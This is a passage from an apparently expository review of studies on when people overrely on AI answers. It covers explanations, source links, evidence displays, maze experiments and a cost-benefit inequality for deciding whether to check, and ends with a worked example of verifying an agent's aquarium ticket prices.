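Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no links averaged 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so participants found the explanations for wrong answers just as convincing. These explanations also discouraged follow-up questions, which participants wrote after 65% of wrong answers with no explanation or links and 28% of wrong answers with an explanation.

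### Contradictions that readers could see

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. A reader can catch the errors in the following two examples without opening a link. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. According to another response, skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs do, but the figures it gave were 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

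People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (*p* = 0.002). The contradictions were unplanned and arose in only three of the responses, so those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Kim and colleagues also claim that people relied less on answers with contradictory explanations than on answers with no explanation, but the difference between the two rates (69.7% and 73.2%) could be due to chance. A contradiction may only have removed the persuasiveness that an explanation adds.

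Seven in ten people accepted an answer even though its own explanation contradicted it. Most people in the experiment by Park and colleagues reported an error when they saw a contradiction, but nobody asked Theta's users to look for one. Some of them may have noticed the conflict without knowing whether to doubt the answer or the figures. They also had only one response to work with. In the preliminary study, a participant who saw ChatGPT give two different years for Tesla's first car reached the right answer after asking about it over three more rounds.

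### Opening a link or counting it

A reader can check an answer against its sources, or treat the presence of sources as a sign of quality without opening them. In the preliminary study, ChatGPT used the wrong board size when answering how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from each square to the next. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources, found the mistake and corrected it.

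Participants in the main experiment also treated sources as a sign of credibility. One wrote, "If Theta supplied sources for its answers, I felt the answers were more credible." Another called missing links "a red flag," and 29 people said they had gone against Theta when it gave none. Counting links is a reasonable shortcut if wrong answers tend to have fewer of them. In this experiment, right and wrong answers were equally likely to have three links, so participants couldn't use the number of links to tell them apart.

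Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and participants opened at least one in only 26% of the cases where they could. The acceptance rates below follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Wrong answers | Accepted |
|---|---|
| No links | 80.5% |
| Links, none opened | 75.8% |
| Links, at least one opened | 63.0% |

People who opened a link rejected more wrong answers, but they took about twice as long (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1). Nearly two-thirds of them still accepted the wrong answer, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They may not have found the passage that mattered, or they may have misunderstood it.

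Opening links also doesn't explain the whole benefit. Out of 616 wrong answers with links and 616 without, people accepted about 49 fewer of those with links. If people who opened links would otherwise have accepted wrong answers as often as everyone else, about 22 of the 49 came from cases where nobody opened a link. That estimate is uncertain because people who open links probably differ from those who don't, and because the difference between unopened links and no links could be due to chance.

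The study design may have made links look more useful than they would be in everyday use. Every participant saw some answers with links and some without, so a missing link stood out as a warning. Users of a product that always adds links would not get that warning. Kim and colleagues also point out that irrelevant or broken links might make a wrong answer look better supported.

### Evidence one click away

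People opened sources far more often when *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the answer. Its 208 participants each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents with a click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's certainty, and a third got neither. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

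Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The evidence took fewer steps to reach, which may explain much of the difference from Theta's links, but the task differed in other ways too. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, and the researchers asked participants to imagine releasing assessments to others.

Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. For wrong verdicts, the rate was 39.5% among people who read an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% among those who read about the system's certainty and 35.5% among those who got no explanation. The differences between these groups were not significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not increase overreliance when people can see the evidence.

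The study cannot show how much the evidence itself helped, because every group had it. The 35.7% also does not mean that these people were better at catching errors than Theta's users. They could choose "do more research" without deciding that the verdict was wrong, and they declined more than a quarter of the right verdicts too.

Explanations led people to read less of the evidence. Of those without one, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Skipping a document saves time if the explanation quotes it fairly. In the windmill example, the explanation of the verdict quoted a passage saying that a windmill at a good site could generate the energy used to build it in three years or less. That was enough for readers who trusted the passage, but they had to open the document to check whether the quotation left anything out.

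Even people who opened the evidence sometimes judged it by its appearance. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants looked for clues in the formatting, the language and especially the use of statistics. One participant usually sided with the system if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources," although nothing identified the sources as respectable. An agent's explanation often contains many prices and dates, which could make it seem credible in the same way even if the numbers are wrong.

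### Less trust, but no more editing

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tried to make checking more precise by matching individual claims to evidence. Their 26 participants, all NASA researchers, edited two texts of about 300 words that a language model had drafted from four papers on Mars exploration. One text compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism. Participants could also question a chatbot about the papers.

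PaperTrail split each chatbot answer into claims and showed which ones matched claims in the papers. It also listed relevant claims that the answer had left out. In the ordinary version, participants could click a highlighted sentence to read the passage behind it. Each participant used PaperTrail for one text and the ordinary version for the other. The experiment therefore compared detailed evidence with sources that were already easy to open, and had no condition without sources.

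Average trust in the language model was 4.22 on a seven-point scale with the ordinary version and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a close to medium effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.44). But people edited the drafts about as much with both versions. Reliance, measured by how similar the final text was to the draft (1 means no edits), was 0.73 with the ordinary version and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.313).

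This measure is a poor indicator of whether people caught errors. Someone who corrects the one wrong number in a draft of 200 counted words gets a reliance score of 0.995, while someone who restyles half the draft but keeps the wrong number gets a much lower one. The researchers did not assess the quality of the edited texts. PaperTrail checked the chatbot's answers, not the draft, so participants had to work out whether a problem in an answer affected the text they were editing.

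Checking took a lot of effort. The system took about 90 seconds to respond to a new question, although answers to prepared questions appeared at once. Participants had a target of about 20 minutes per text. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one said it had led them to depend on the AI more and spend less time checking. Participants also rated PaperTrail as harder to use than the ordinary version. The sample may understate the problem, because the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who said that slow responses had kept them from engaging with the information.

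The participants became more sceptical, but a sceptical person who has no time to check the draft may still hand it in. One participant thought some of what the AI told them was inaccurate but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand."

### Costs and benefits in a maze

These results might all depend on whether checking is worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of doing a task, or of checking the AI's answer, against what they would gain by getting it right. An explanation that takes as much effort to check as the task takes to do gives them no new reason to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, who led the studies of Magentic-UI, also coauthored this paper.

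A simple inequality, which the paper does not use, captures the idea. Let *q* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *C* the cost of the check in time and effort. Checking is worthwhile when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose an agent is wrong one time in ten, a check catches 80% of its errors and an error costs $50. The check is then worth up to $4, or 12 minutes to someone who values their time at $20 an hour. If the check caught only 40% of the errors, it would be worth up to six minutes. People rarely know these numbers, so in practice whether they check depends on how large the risk and the effort seem to them.

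Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, using a task that let the researchers control the effort required. Participants had to choose which of four possible exits a maze's starting point led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. In some conditions, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When its suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake. Participants first did practice mazes and learned after each one whether they had been right.

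#### Harder mazes

In the first study, the mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the large ones. People can find the exit of a small maze almost as quickly as they can trace the AI's path, but in a large maze, tracing the path is much quicker.

#### Harder explanations

The second study replaced the colored line with written directions such as "left, up, right." The directions described the same path and contained the same mistake, but participants had to match each word to a square. On both medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the line. An exploratory analysis found no difference between the written directions and no explanation.

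A small third study made the AI's mistakes more obvious on large mazes. For 16 people, the line stopped where it hit a wall, and for 15 others, it turned blue from that point on. None of the 15 accepted any of the wrong answers they saw, about three each or roughly 45 in total. However, like the explanations of robot plans that Chen, Yang and colleagues tested, the blue line requires software that has already detected the error.

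#### Higher rewards

In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was 50 cents.

The estimates in the table come from the researchers' statistical models and are not percentage points. A positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first.

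| Comparison | Maze | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation and colored line | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| No explanation and colored line | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| No explanation and colored line | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written directions and colored line | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written directions and colored line | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
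| 1-cent bonus and 50-cent bonus | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The interval for medium mazes is wide, so the colored line may have helped there too. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because the second and third studies included people from the first.

In the fifth study, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation drawn as a colored line on medium mazes than on small ones. They also gave up about 19 more credits for the line than for written directions on medium mazes. People valued an explanation more when it saved them more effort, although 100 credits were worth ten cents at most.

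#### Choice or visibility

The results on difficulty may have a simpler explanation, which is that people notice a line crossing a wall because it is easy to see, without deciding whether to look. The bonus is better evidence that people choose whether to check, because only the reward changed and the mazes and displays stayed the same. People could evidently catch more of the errors than they did for one cent.

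Mazes are also unusually easy to check. The AI's path showed every step needed to justify its answer, so a wrong answer always came with a visible flaw. An agent's explanation may omit the faulty step or describe it falsely, as in the pizza order that was missing an item. In those cases, making the explanation easier to check would not help users find the error, because the explanation doesn't show it.

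### Whether the account fits the other experiments

The experiments with sources fit this account fairly well. Theta's explanations gave people more to read but usually no way to check it. Links gave them a way to check, but following the links doubled the time people spent, and participants earned a fixed $3.75 however many answers they got right. A contradiction within the explanation took less effort to check, requiring only a glance or a little arithmetic. Participants in the fact-checking study also received a fixed payment, but the evidence was one click away and most of them opened it.

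Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that checking took their participants too much effort for what they stood to gain. In the inequality, PaperTrail may have raised *q*, people's estimate of the chance that the model was wrong. But *C* was high, and *L* was close to zero for unpaid volunteers editing a text that nobody would publish, so even strong distrust would not have made a long check worthwhile.

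The same flexibility is a weakness of the account, because any explanation that fails to help can be said to have taken too much effort to check. None of the three experiments with sources measured that effort or varied it separately, so their results are compatible with the account but don't test it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also present their interpretation of earlier failures as a conjecture. A proper test would present the same source in different ways, such as a link to a website, a document on the same screen or a highlighted passage, and compare how many wrong answers people accept. It could also vary the reward.

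The account also deals mainly with whether people check. The people who opened Theta's links had already made the effort to check, and most still accepted the wrong answer. If checking takes less effort, people may do more of the easy checks that missed the errors in the checklist study.

### When an explanation allows verification

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability*, which Kim and colleagues cite, argues that an explanation helps people decide whether to accept an AI's advice only as far as it lets them verify that the advice is right. An account of the AI's reasoning is not enough unless people can use it to check the advice.

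The colored line through the maze passes this test. If it reaches an exit without crossing a wall, the exit must be right, and the reader can see this without judging how reliable the AI is. Most of Theta's explanations fail the test. A paragraph of plausible facts supports the answer only if the facts are true, and the reader cannot confirm them from the paragraph. The three contradictory explanations were partial exceptions, because a reader could use them to detect a fault but not to confirm that an answer was right.

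The maze studies also show that an explanation has to make verification easy enough that people do it, not merely possible. The written directions let people verify the AI's path as completely as the colored line did, yet they seem to have been no better than no explanation.

In the later fact-checking study, explanations that quoted the evidence did not significantly reduce the use of wrong verdicts, even though participants could compare the quotations with the documents. This does not refute the argument, because people without an explanation had the same documents and could also verify the verdict. The result suggests that the documents can provide most of the help in checking a verdict, and that an explanation adds little unless it helps people find the right passage or shows them something the documents lack.

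### A link to one price

Both arguments apply to one execution detail in the invented aquarium example, the $40 that the agent read as the adult ticket price. A link lets the family verify this number, but the effort depends on where it leads. If it opens the aquarium's home page, they have to find the ticket page, choose a date and look for the adult price. If it opens the ticket page with the agent's date selected and the price highlighted, they need only a few seconds. If the date isn't selected, they might see a weekend price of $45 and reject a number that the agent read correctly.

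Even the best link only verifies that the page listed a price of $40, not that the family would save money, which also depends on the youth price, the membership price and where the family lives. The agent guessed the $30 youth price, so no page can confirm it. If the agent cited the ticket page for that number anyway, every price would appear to have a source, and a reader would have to open the link to find that the page lists no $30 youth ticket.

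The family also has little reason to check the youth price if they only want to know whether to buy the membership. Two adults would pay $320 for four visits, more than the $300 membership, so the membership saves money whatever the youth ticket costs. In the inequality, the loss from this error is zero for that decision, although the reported saving is still wrong.

The assumption about residency could change the decision. Suppose Washington residents pay $25 per adult and $20 per youth, and the membership still costs $300. Four visits would then cost $280, and a resident family would lose $20 by buying the membership. The family would not discover this by following the link to the $40 price, because that price is correct for visitors from elsewhere. If the assumption about residency were listed, they could spot the problem with almost no effort, since they already know where they live.
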